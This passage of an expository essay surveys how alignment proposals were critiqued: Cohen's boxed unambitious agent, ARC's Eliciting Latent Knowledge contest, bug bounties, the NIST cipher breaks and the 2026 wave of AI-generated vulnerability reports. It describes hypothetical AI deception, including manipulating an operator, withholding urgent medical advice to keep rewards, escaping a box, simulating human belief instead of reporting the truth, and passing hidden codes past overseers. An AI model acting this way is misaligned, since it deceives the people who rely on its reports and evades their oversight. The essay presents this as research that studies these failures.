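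Suppose that simulating the true physics takes 10¹⁵ steps per episode and β is 0.999. The penalty multiplies that world-model's weight by 0.999 to the power 10¹⁵, which is about e^(−10¹²). Another program could use the same physics to calculate in advance the right predictions for every possible sequence of actions and observations in the first N episodes, and store them in a table. The table would be enormous, but K(s) measures only the short program that generates it, which is just a few bits longer than the original. During an episode, this second world-model only looks up the answer, so it avoids nearly all of the penalty.

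Ordinary physics would be favored only if specifying N took about 10¹² bits. Since even enormous numbers can have short descriptions, N would have to be larger than the busy beaver number for 10¹², which is roughly the largest number that any program of that length can produce before it stops. Until the agent had gone through that many episodes, the speed penalty meant to make it safe would have no effect.

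An infinite series of episodes eventually exceeds even this number, so the theorem still holds. But nobody wanted a guarantee that begins to work only then. Cohen said he remembered thinking about calculations done in advance, but not noticing how bad the problem was before the limit. Christiano also suspected that at some finite stage the leading world-models would contain scheming intelligences like Dai's aliens. Cohen put the chance of this at about one in five, said that was very high for such a risk, and conceded the point.

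### Changes between the versions

| | First version, early 2019 | May 2019 | AAAI conference, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in the title | Benign | Unambitious | Unambitious |
| How the prior measures simplicity | Shortest program that writes out the model | Number of states in the model's machine | Left largely open |
| Resource it penalises | Time | Time | Memory used during an episode |
| Main assumptions behind the safety result | Useless Computation, Natural Prior | Stronger Useless Computation, No Grue | Space Requirements |
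| Amnesia antechamber | Yes | Yes | No |

The May 2019 prior shows the clearest link between a comment and a change. In his notes on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen says he replaced description length with the number of states in response to Christiano's point. A huge table of stored answers needs a huge number of states, so a world-model can no longer include one with a penalty of only a few bits. Cohen had mentioned this option in the thread but rejected it because he expected it to favour universal machines, which can imitate any other machine.

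The new title can also be traced to Dai, who had objected that an agent that would manipulate its operator's mind for a higher reward is hardly benign. When Cohen asked for alternatives, Dai suggested "unambitious". In his note, Cohen gives a slightly different reason for the change. He had formally shown only that the agent was unambitious, though he still suspected that it would be benign throughout its life.

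Another reader suggested the name "No Grue" for the Natural Prior Assumption, and Cohen adopted it. In a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, something is "grue" if it is green until a certain date and blue afterwards, so all the evidence that emeralds are green fits "grue" equally well. The assumption rules out world-models of this kind. The design of the box also came out of the comments, in Cohen's reply to a sceptic. He described a glass room inside two vacuums and two concrete shells, where the operator types by blocking laser beams and explosives destroy everything if air leaks into a vacuum. The published paper has an appendix on the box.

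No such record exists for other changes. Cohen strengthened the Useless Computation Assumption in May, but he does not mention Krueger's comment about it in his note. He also does not credit anyone with the 2020 prior, which he calls "totally different, and much better". In a later, extended version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) thank Dai, Christiano and Tom Everitt for their feedback but do not say what it changed.

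### The assumption about memory

The 2020 prior penalises memory use instead of slowness. Each world-model has limited memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes, and the prior gives less weight to models with a higher limit. A model that treats the outside world as frozen while the door is shut can wait until the episode is over to compute all outside events. A model that predicts rewards from outside events has to keep track of them during the episode, which should take more memory. The Space Requirements Assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that gives the agent a reason to influence the outside world needs more memory than the true model.

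Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in a public ranking of AI agents on simple control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they compared the number of numbers needed to describe the task's state with the width of the smallest neural network that scored above the median. A task with 2 numbers needed a width of 20, and one with 24 needed 1,600. The trend is rough, since the other task with 24 numbers needed only 400 and one with 3 needed only 8. Several of the networks also came from methods that learn which actions to take without building a model of the world. Cohen and colleagues do not claim to settle the matter, and they say a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

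This assumption applies only to models that will stay accurate in all future episodes, so it does not rule out Dai's aliens, who are waiting to deceive the agent. The theorem still relies on those aliens eventually failing. The forum post has threads for the four original assumptions but none for this one, although most of the safety argument now depends on it.

### Objections that remained

One reader of the first version described a world-model that could steer the agent without making a false prediction that anyone could check. Suppose that reply A would earn 0.9 and suits the model's hidden purposes, while reply B would earn 0.95. The model correctly predicts 0.9 for A and falsely predicts 0 for B. As long as A earns at least as much as the mentor's best reply, the agent always prints A, and the false prediction about B is never exposed. Cohen answered that a model that chose replies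 for their outside effects would break the Useless Computation Assumption, and that a model that didn't would be harmless. The reader thought such a model might save time by not working out the replies it steered the agent away from. In the published version, the assumption about memory has to exclude such a model instead.

Other objections concerned usefulness. The agent is rewarded for answers that look good to the operator, whether or not they are good. Dai gave the example of an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether to seek emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, the agent will say no, because the operator would otherwise leave and end the rewards. Cohen accepted that the agent could do only tasks that an operator can score without leaving the room. He argued that if the agent is safe, people can experiment until its answers improve. A cancer researcher could test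 one of its proposals, find out why it fails and return better able to judge its answers.

Dai doubted that this kind of experimenting was safe. The agent might win its rewards by converting the operator to a persuasive but harmful set of ideas, which the operator would then spread. If people blocked each form of manipulation as they found it and tried again, they would be more likely to come across a disastrous one. Cohen thought a disaster was unlikely if nothing was aiming for it. Another reader saw a conflict between safety and usefulness, since the agent would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator. Making the operator harder to manipulate would make breaking out of the box relatively more attractive. Cohen agreed that everything depended on the box being secure, but was much more confident that engineers could build a secure one.

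Christiano mainly worried about competitiveness, because he expected people who relied on answers that merely look good to fall behind rivals with less restricted AI advisers. He also asked why anyone with such a good model of physics would not just simulate a person and give them a long time to think. Cohen answered that his agent would get more from the same computation, and that later researchers could replace its impossible calculations with practical approximations.

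The 2021 paper proposes two variants that aim for correct answers. In one, the agent earns its score by helping the operator predict events accurately, which Cohen had called his original plan in the thread. The other puts two debating AIs in the box with the judge, and both lose if the door opens early. Dai had already pointed out in 2019 that a debater about to lose could claim that its opponent was taking over the judge's mind and that the judge must stop reading the opponent's messages. The judge could not then safely ask the accused debater to reply. Cohen suggested making the accuser refute the opponent's words instead, but this works only if exposing manipulation is easier than carrying it out. Neither of them knew how to test that without putting a person in the room.

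## A prize contest with fixed rules for breaking proposals

Paul Christiano won $145 in Cohen's competition. Three years later, his organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ran a much larger contest. ARC published in advance the counterexamples that a proposal had to survive. Outsiders then submitted designs, and ARC tried to break them.

### A diamond that may not be there

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrated the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many sequences of actions, most of them too complicated for people to follow, and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video looks best. One plan might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The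 videos would look the same, but the AI could hardly predict the second one correctly without working out that the picture would be there. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting an AI to report facts like this one.

An obvious approach is to add a second output, called the reporter, which uses the AI's internal calculations to answer questions. People train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One, a direct translator, finds the part of the AI's model that represents the diamond and puts it into words. The other, a human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

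| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training examples come only from cases like the first two rows, because people would mislabel cases like the third. Yudkowsky's smiley-face example had the same structure, with two rules that fit every training example and differ only later. If people mislabel some of the training examples, the human simulator has an advantage because it reproduces their mistakes.

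### Builder and breaker

Christiano and his co-authors treated the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker looks for a case in which it fails. A round goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a possible world, including how the AI makes its predictions and how people understand what they see.
3. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that world.
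4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training might produce instead.
5. The builder can try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that the training would produce the honest reporter after all.

The builder may not dismiss the breaker's story as unlikely. Under this worst-case rule, a single possible case is enough to defeat a method. The breaker must show that the AI understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong and that it knows better. The breaker does not win the round with a borderline case, in which people could reasonably disagree about what the AI knew.

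In most of the test cases, both the AI and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables, such as the diamond's position and the picture on the camera, with arrows showing which depend on which. Christiano and colleagues did not expect real neural networks to be this tidy, but they argued that a method that works on messy systems should also work on a tidy one, and that simple cases are quicker to reason about. The choice confused some readers. *Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?*, written by an outsider, argued that the problem seemed to forbid assumptions about the AI's architecture while the examples made them.

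### Penalising complexity

The builder proposes to penalise complicated reporters during training, in the hope that the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, while the translator only has to map human concepts to parts of the AI's model.

The breaker answers that the human simulator's length depends only on how complicated people are, while the translator's length also depends on how much the AI's concepts differ from human ones. The following figures are invented.

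| The AI predicts in terms of | Length of direct translator | Length of human simulator | The penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid objects | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Translator |
| Molecules | 300,000 | 1,000,000 | Translator |
| Fields | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Simulator |

The builder can shorten the translator by training a separate reporter for each question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator then needs only a few entries of the dictionary, while the simulator still needs the whole human model. But if the AI's concepts are strange enough, even one entry can be longer than the human model. Christiano and his co-authors admitted that their example with layers of physics was unrealistic, since the physical world is only finitely complex, but they thought translation might be complicated even for the neural networks of the time.

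### Penalising computation time

Next, the builder proposes to penalise slow reporters. To answer even one question, a human simulator has to work through everything a person would infer from the video, whereas a translator can look up the answer in calculations the AI has already done.

The breaker can start by reusing the previous counterexample. If the AI's network has 10¹³ variables, finding the diamond may mean checking a large share of them, which is slow even if each check is quick. But this is not quite enough, because the human simulator can also be slow. It makes the best inferences it can from the video, and some of those are extremely hard. The translator could keep its advantage by reusing inferences the AI has already made.

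The breaker therefore has to assume that the training questions never require very hard inferences about what a person would believe. The builder can object that the world is full of hard inferences, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message. The breaker replies that the AI could not read the message either, so the translator would also get that question wrong and gain no advantage. Someone might still find training questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. Christiano and his co-authors considered this approach more hopeful than anything they had tried before and left it open.

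Another of their rounds produced a counterexample that came up again in the contest. The video is the last thing the AI calculates, so the builder penalises reporters that rely on late calculations. The breaker imagines a thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the AI can predict what people will believe before it has calculated whether the thief steals the diamond. A reporter that stops as soon as it has worked out either the truth or what people will believe finishes early, and reports that the diamond is safe.

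### What an entry had to survive

In early 2022 ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for new training methods. *Prizes for ELK proposals* set out the rules and listed nine features of a world in which all the known methods failed. In that world, for example, the AI's model is arbitrarily large, simulating a person is easy, and some tampering looks innocent to everyone. Entrants had to propose a method that worked in a world with all nine features, or argue that some of the features were impossible or could not occur together.

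An entry could win a prize without solving the problem. A method earned at least $5,000 if the breaker had to add something new to the world to defeat it. The $50,000 prize was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. If several people submitted the same idea during the contest, ARC could publish it with a counterexample, which later entries also had to address. ARC had already done this with proposals by David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit, who received a total of $11,000.

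These rules specified how serious a flaw had to be to count, which forum critics usually leave open. But ARC was not an independent adjudicator, because it set the problem, broke the entries and awarded the money.

### 197 proposals and their families

By the first deadline, 25 people had submitted 30 distinct proposals, and eight of them shared $70,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC had received 197 proposals by the end of the contest. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the maximum prize of $50,000.

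ARC sorted about 90% of the entries into families by the counterexample that defeated them. Most entrants had explored approaches ARC had also considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much they would converge. Of the 29 individuals or teams on its list of winners by family, 16 had proposed some version of rewarding the reporter for answers that help a second AI. The second AI might have to guess the first one's internal state, for example. A direct translator's answers contain real information about the vault, so they should be more useful than a human simulator's.

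The simplest counterexample is a hidden code. A reporter could choose its wording to pass information to the second AI while telling people only what they would believe anyway. ARC thought this was nearly always possible, so entries that the code defeated received only a mention. Many entrants had anticipated it, and allowed only a few possible answers or required answers to different questions to be consistent. The breaker then needed a subtler code, in which the reporter invents details that the video doesn't settle, such as events on the dark side of the moon, and uses them to carry the message. ARC wasn't sure this would be easy in every case, so it had to assume a world in which it was. These entrants won a prize because defeating their proposals required that extra assumption.

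| Proposal | Counterexample | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the AI's internal state | The reporter uses the state like dice, to pick one of the stories a person would find believable | Mention |
| Penalise a reporter that someone could adapt to predict people | The reporter contains a human simulator in scrambled form | Mention |
| Penalise answers that change sharply when the world changes slightly | The AI stores its knowledge as sentences, so a tiny change such as adding "not" reverses the facts | Prize |
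| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger AIs | A new way of predicting takes over, and simulating people is easier than learning to translate it | Prize |
| Use the reporter to edit the AI's model, then check that the results make sense | The reporter detects the edit and describes what a person would expect to follow | Prize |

Several of the winners had worked on earlier designs. Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in debate, shared a prize for proposing a series of reporters. Victoria Krakovna shared a prize for a proposal in the largest family.

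The entrants' agreement is weak evidence that few other ideas remain, because they had all read the same report. Researchers can use overlap to estimate how much everyone has missed when searches are independent. ARC also warned that failing to win did not consistently mean an idea was worthless. It had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and did not plan to correct its mistakes.

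One unsuccessful entrant described their idea in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*. They would deliberately train one output to be a human simulator and penalise the real reporter for using a similar amount of computation or looking at the same parts of the AI. They had also supplied a counterexample, in which a dishonest reporter wastes some computation and looks at a few irrelevant parts. They guessed that they had lost because the counterexample might have been too obvious or too close to an existing one.

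Credit was also difficult to assign. One winner of a retroactive prize estimated that they would have been half as likely to have their idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, they said they had suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money and believed ARC had done so.

### The hours it took

ARC ran the contest mostly to find people to hire, as Holden Karnofsky explained in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. He expected most entrants to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules, because the report was dense and nobody had tested it for clarity. He later won prizes, although he had never written machine learning code. He thought an entrant needed only a basic understanding of deep learning and a vague idea of what a Bayes net is.

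Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report but did not work for ARC, recorded spending about 100 hours on it. In that time she developed the beginnings of one proposal. This took her less than half an hour, so having an idea was evidently quick once she understood the problem. The following year, a LessWrong moderator guessed that the community had spent hundreds of hours on ELK, and knew of no new proposal that anyone considered extremely promising.

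An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, ran from 2017 to 2019 and rewarded good work on alignment in general. Its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, which shows that a repeated open call can lose entrants quickly. The total was about half what ARC received in two months. ARC had a single problem, a long report explaining it and a large budget, and it is unclear which of these attracted people.

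Alex Turner, who later developed impact penalties, described writing two of his entries for the earlier prize. One was about whitelisting, which permits an agent to make only changes on an approved list. He had the core idea in about an hour, then worked on it for five to ten hours a week over several months. Abram Demski then commented that its most damning failure was the agent's incentive to stop other people from changing things. Turner found a response on a flight after about five hours, and spent another eight formalising it and improving the presentation. The prize therefore rewarded a fix for a flaw that an ordinary comment had pointed out. In a discussion of the hours people had spent, someone concluded that the money would do more good by bringing in new people than by rewarding the best work. ARC's contest had some success at that, since one retroactive winner had been on LessWrong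 for only a month and said that the award made them want to try harder.

### Maxwell's hidden sensor

Maxwell disputed one of the counterexamples that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had published in answer to the early proposals. He had suggested keeping a second sensor secret from the AI, so that people could use it to check whether the camera feed was accurate. In ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the breaker replies that the AI might notice the sensor or infer its position from people's past actions. A human simulator could then predict the readings of both sensors and what a person would believe after seeing them, so the AI would again have a reason to choose plans that fool everyone.

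Maxwell answered that people control the AI's data, and that this allows a different arrangement:

1. Train a judging program on the plan, the camera's readings and the hidden sensor's readings. Choose examples that it can get right only by trusting the hidden sensor about the area around it.
2. When the AI is choosing plans, replace the hidden sensor's readings with a fixed recording in which nothing happens.
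3. The recording is the same for every plan, so no plan can score higher by fooling the hidden sensor. People can still look at the real readings.

Maxwell called the idea half-baked. One weakness is that the judging program has learned to rely on the hidden sensor, so it may miss a thief standing beside that sensor, even in full view of the camera. But his argument shows that the counterexample depends on how people use the extra readings, something the breaker had not specified.

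Maxwell also defended a proposal to ask the AI what hypothetical sensors would show. People could teach it to do this with edited recordings. For instance, if a robot arm broke a microphone, they could splice in sound from a replacement so that footsteps remained audible. ARC replied that the AI might simply learn to predict how people edit recordings, which would recreate the original problem. Maxwell wanted credit for assumptions that engineers could probably satisfy, but the rules required him to rule out every case in which those assumptions failed. ARC had said that it was "only claiming that these failures are possible".

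### Whether the worst case is the right test

In *My research methodology*, Christiano defends the worst-case rule mainly as a way to work faster. Finding one story in which a method fails is easier than working out how it usually behaves, and researchers can use toy cases to do it. A method that survived would also be useful whatever future AI is like. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25% to 50%. If the search failed, he expected to find simple cases in which the problem seems unavoidable.

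A story can still fail under this rule. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI predicts the world by simulating every atom. He rejected that story after noticing that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. He kept a version with a less detailed simulation. But when Rohin Shah asked how he decided that a story was good enough to abandon a method, Christiano answered that he regards a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, and so has "a pretty low bar".

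Christiano compares this to the beginnings of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and gradually turned them into exact definitions. He concedes that failure stories about AI are harder to make exact than the hard cases computer scientists usually study. He also thought there was about an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter, so he wanted people to do both theory and experiments.

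Demski, who won a prize for the proposal about editing the AI's model, adapted the game to probabilities in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. His builder argues that a plan will probably work and may say that a counterexample is unlikely, but must state this as an explicit assumption. The breaker then asks whether the counterexample makes that assumption too doubtful, and whether it suggests many similar counterexamples that are likely when taken together. For example, if a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each 95% likely, the chance that all five hold is about 77%. If a counterexample lowers one of them to 60%, that chance falls to about 49%. Under the worst-case rule, this counterexample would eliminate the plan, as would one that lowered the assumption only to 94%.

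A commenter on Demski's post thought even this version had a harmful tendency, because researchers who treat each speculative danger as real and design around it end up in "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter gave the example of an AI that first learns by imitating people and then earns rewards for approaching a diamond. A breaker would point out that the AI might learn to pursue the reward process instead of the diamond. Rather than abandon simple training for a complicated scheme, the commenter wanted to examine the network to find out which goal it learns under which training settings. Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument. He suggested that how he applied the method might be at fault, if researchers treat counterexamples as final and never return to the ideas they had set aside.

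The commenter is right that a failure story doesn't show how often the failure would happen. One of the report's authors told a reader much the same, and said that without the worst-case assumption they would turn to messier reasoning based on experiments. The worst-case rule can therefore help people avoid wasted work when they want a guarantee, but to choose the best available method they need Demski's version or measurements.

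### Eliciting knowledge from language models

Christiano had put the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. After the contest, the Alignment Research Center turned to the question of how to formalise the assumption that quantities are independent until there is a reason to think otherwise. It considered this more basic question central to ELK.

Other researchers began to test methods on language models. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) recounts, Mallen and Belrose trained models to give wrong answers and showed that simple probes, which read a model's internal activity, could recover the right ones. *Split Personality Training* trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the first leaves out. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies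 that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to expose the secret was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue.

These results support the commenter's view that fairly simple methods can work in practice. But the researchers had chosen the hidden facts themselves, so they could check whether a method had found them, which nobody can do in the vault for the cases that matter most.

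The 2022 counterexamples still apply to new methods. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the direct translator and the human simulator to explain its aim. The method trains a model on judgements labelled by the quality of the evaluator, then asks the model for the answer an ideal evaluator would give. Some contest entrants had proposed nearly the same method. The Alignment Research Center answered that the model might learn only how the labels relate to the judgements it has seen, and behave badly when given a label that no real evaluator could have earned.

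## Security bug bounties and public attacks on ciphers

Software companies were paying outsiders to find flaws long before the Alignment Research Center ran its contest. They can usually check a reported flaw by running the attack, whereas the Center had to judge by argument whether each counterexample worked.

### From report to fix

A bug bounty is an offer to pay people who report security flaws in a piece of software. The browser maker Netscape started one in 1995, according to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021), and many large technology companies now have them. A report usually goes through five stages:

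1. The company publishes a scope, which lists the software it will pay for and the kinds of flaw that count.
2. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately, with instructions for reproducing it.
3. Someone triages the report, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether anyone has reported it before. Many companies use a platform such as HackerOne to help with this.
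4. The company pays the first person to report the flaw, usually more if the flaw is serious.
5. Developers fix the flaw, and the researcher may then publish the details.

Google's bounty for open-source software covers the latest versions of the software in Google's public repositories, as well as settings such as repository access rules (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Rewards range from $100 to $31,337, depending on the severity of the flaw and the importance of the project.

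The instructions in the second stage prevent most arguments about whether a flaw is real. If a researcher reports that a malformed image makes a browser write to memory it should not touch, the person doing the triage opens the image in a test copy of the browser and checks whether that happens. They don't need to trust the researcher or know how the researcher found the flaw.

The AI company Anthropic used its Claude models to search the code of Mozilla's Firefox browser. Claude found inputs that crashed Firefox, and it found them faster than Anthropic's staff could check them. Mozilla asked for all of them in bulk, even those that might not matter for security. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 separate reports. Mozilla fixed most of the problems in its next few releases, mainly Firefox 148.

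People can still disagree about whether a demonstrated behaviour is a security flaw or an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), he wrote that about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year described "just a bug". In those cases the program misbehaved, but an attacker could not gain anything from it.

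### What the payment records show

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments for flaws in two browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox, or roughly $1,160 and $3,000 each. The rewarded flaws made up 28% of those that Google patched and listed in its security advisories, and 24% of Mozilla's. The bounties therefore added substantially to the companies' other ways of finding flaws but did not come close to replacing them. Most recipients received only one reward.

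SecurityWeek reported the paper's estimate that bounties were between two and several hundred times as cost-effective as hiring security researchers. Part of the saving comes from paying only for success. The company pays nothing to someone who searches for a month and finds no bugs, just as the Alignment Research Center paid nothing to unsuccessful entrants in its contest.

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) used the public records of 35 HackerOne bounties to study how the rate of discovery changes over time. After an early peak, the number of rewards per week fell roughly in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the number of weeks since launch. On that curve, a bounty that pays for 100 flaws in its first week pays for about 57 in its fourth and 21 in its fifty-second. Individual bounties varied, and the rate for Twitter's stayed almost constant.

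The decline is steeper for each researcher. Within a single bounty, the chance of finding a k-th flaw fell as k^−1.85, while the total reward for finding that many rose only as k^1.40. Maillart and colleagues used the product of the two as the expected payoff. It fell as k^−0.45, so the payoff for a tenth flaw was about a third of that for the first. Researchers therefore do better by moving to fresh software. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new bounty that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one.

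The number of flaws found rose as h^1.10, where h is the number of participants, so a bounty with twice as many people found about 2.1 times as many flaws. Maillart and colleagues explain this by supposing that each person has particular skills and habits of thought, finds the flaws those reveal, and then runs out. They advise companies to focus on recruiting people who have never looked at the software, rather than on keeping those who have already done well. They also criticise Uber for using its bounty to choose people to hire, since anyone who doesn't expect a job may lose interest. The Alignment Research Center's contest was also meant to identify people to hire.

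Nobody recorded how long people spent searching, a weakness in these figures that Maillart and colleagues partly acknowledge. Finds may drop because flaws become harder to see or because people leave. Software with many flaws may also attract more people, which would link participants to finds even if the extra people contributed little. Sridhar and Ng (2021) tried to address such problems by applying instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating causation from correlation, to a large private dataset. They concluded that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types. Ng worked for HackerOne, which has an interest in that conclusion.

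The drop in flaws found suggests that a quiet comment thread is not good evidence that a design is sound. Comments on a forum post also tend to come early, and the early comments on prover-estimator debate missed the error in its theorem.

### Designs that anyone may attack

Most objective designs exist only on paper, so they are closer to ciphers than to software, which is already built when people attack it. A cipher is a mathematical specification that its designers publish with a claim about how much computation an attacker would need to break it.

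In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to submit designs that would withstand quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption now in use. The designs became public in 2017, and over several rounds anyone could try to break them. In 2022 researchers broke two designs that had lasted into the late rounds.

| | Rainbow | SIKE |
|---|---|---|
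| Purpose | Digital signatures | Agreeing on a secret key |
| First publication | 2005 | 2011, for SIDH, the protocol underneath it |
| Stage in the contest | Finalist | Fourth round |
| Age at the break | About 17 years | About 11 years |
| Work needed at the lowest security level | A weekend on a laptop | About an hour on one processor core |

A Rainbow public key is a set of quadratic equations in many variables. Anyone can check a signature by putting its numbers into the equations, but forging one requires solving them, which is extremely slow if the equations have no pattern. The key's owner built the equations in layers and can solve them one layer at a time.

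Ward Beullens's *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022) attacks Rainbow's hidden layers instead of solving its equations directly. The attack picks a set of numbers at random. If the choice is lucky, part of the hidden structure must satisfy many linear equations, which are easy to solve and remove most of the variables. A laptop can solve what is left. If the choice is unlucky, the attacker tries again. The attack was faster than earlier ones for every version submitted to NIST, but practical only at the lowest security level.

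SIKE lets two people, Alice and Bob, agree on a key over a public channel. Both start from the same elliptic curve, a type of equation, and each follows a secret path through a vast network of related curves. Each then publishes the curve at the end of the path and what the path did to a few auxiliary points, which the other person needs to complete the exchange. The design is secure only if nobody can work out the path from this information.

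Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found a way to test a guess about a small part of the path. They credit a "glue-and-split" theorem by Ernst Kani in their abstract, which Schneier on Security reprinted in *SIKE Broken* (2022). The attacker uses the auxiliary points to glue two curves into a more complicated object and carries it through a series of steps. At the end, the object splits into two curves again if the guess was right, and almost never does otherwise.

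Letting an attacker check each step of a path separately is so damaging because it greatly reduces the number of tests needed. In a simplified example, a path has 100 steps with three choices at each. There are about 5 × 10^47 possible paths, far too many to try, but an attacker who can check each step separately needs at most 300 tests.

Cryptographers had suspected for years that the design's auxiliary points were a weakness. The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC* quotes the mathematician Steven Galbraith, who called them "an annoyance and a potential weakness" and listed several earlier attacks that had used them. Castryck and Decru used Kani's theorem, a 1997 result from pure mathematics that the earlier critics lacked. The case supports the idea that a critic with different knowledge can find a flaw that further effort by the same people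 would not, although Castryck and Decru were specialists in cryptography, not outsiders.

Almost nobody disputed the result, because Castryck and Decru published a program along with the paper. Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a small version of SIKE. Two days after the paper appeared, Sutherland (2022) showed in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that the program broke this version in under five minutes. It broke the three stronger versions in about 2, 8 and 20 hours. Within days, the security company NCC Group had written its own version of the attack, which it explained in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*. David Jao, who had helped invent SIKE, told The Hacker News (2022) that the work "breaks SIKE", and NIST decided not to standardise SIKE. Hibbard and Yudkowsky, by contrast, never agreed on whether the smiley-face argument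 was right.

Both breaks exposed a false assumption about how hard a mathematical problem was. Jao could also identify B-SIDH as broken, because it made the same assumption. CSIDH and SQIsign did not make it and, as far as he knew, were not directly affected.

Years of expert review still had value, since the contest did what NIST wanted and both designs were broken before they became standards. But surviving review is limited evidence that a design is secure. A month before the attack on SIKE, its eleven-year record looked reassuring, and nobody could have told from that record that an already published theorem would break it.

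### The flood of 2026

By 2026, AI models had made flaws much easier to report, and checking the reports became the bottleneck. The curl project had this problem early. Its team closed its bug bounty at the end of January because rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. *curl security moves again* (2026) explains that the team moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, decided that this was a mistake, and moved back on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

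The invented reports then largely stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg described a new problem, a heavy stream of good reports prepared with AI. Better models and the end of the payments came at about the same time, and either could explain the change. But bounties that still paid kept receiving bad reports, which suggests that the money mattered. Submissions to the platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

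Other organisations paused or changed their bounties:

- The Internet Bug Bounty, which had awarded over $1.5 million since 2012, stopped taking new reports in March. It had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on helping to fix them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports HackerOne's view that this balance had to change.
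- Google had complained in March about invented and trivial flaws, as Keverenge (2026) recounts in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. It said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the "vast majority" were not valid, and it promised an update in early 2027.
- Google also lowered Chrome payouts and raised some Android ones. It now favours reports with concrete proof, a feasible attack and ideally a suggested fix, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

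The largest public record of AI-found flaws comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic has given its models to security researchers since April 2026. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source part of the work. The totals below are from 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
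| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without outside review, so some may be wrong. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of all the reported flaws.

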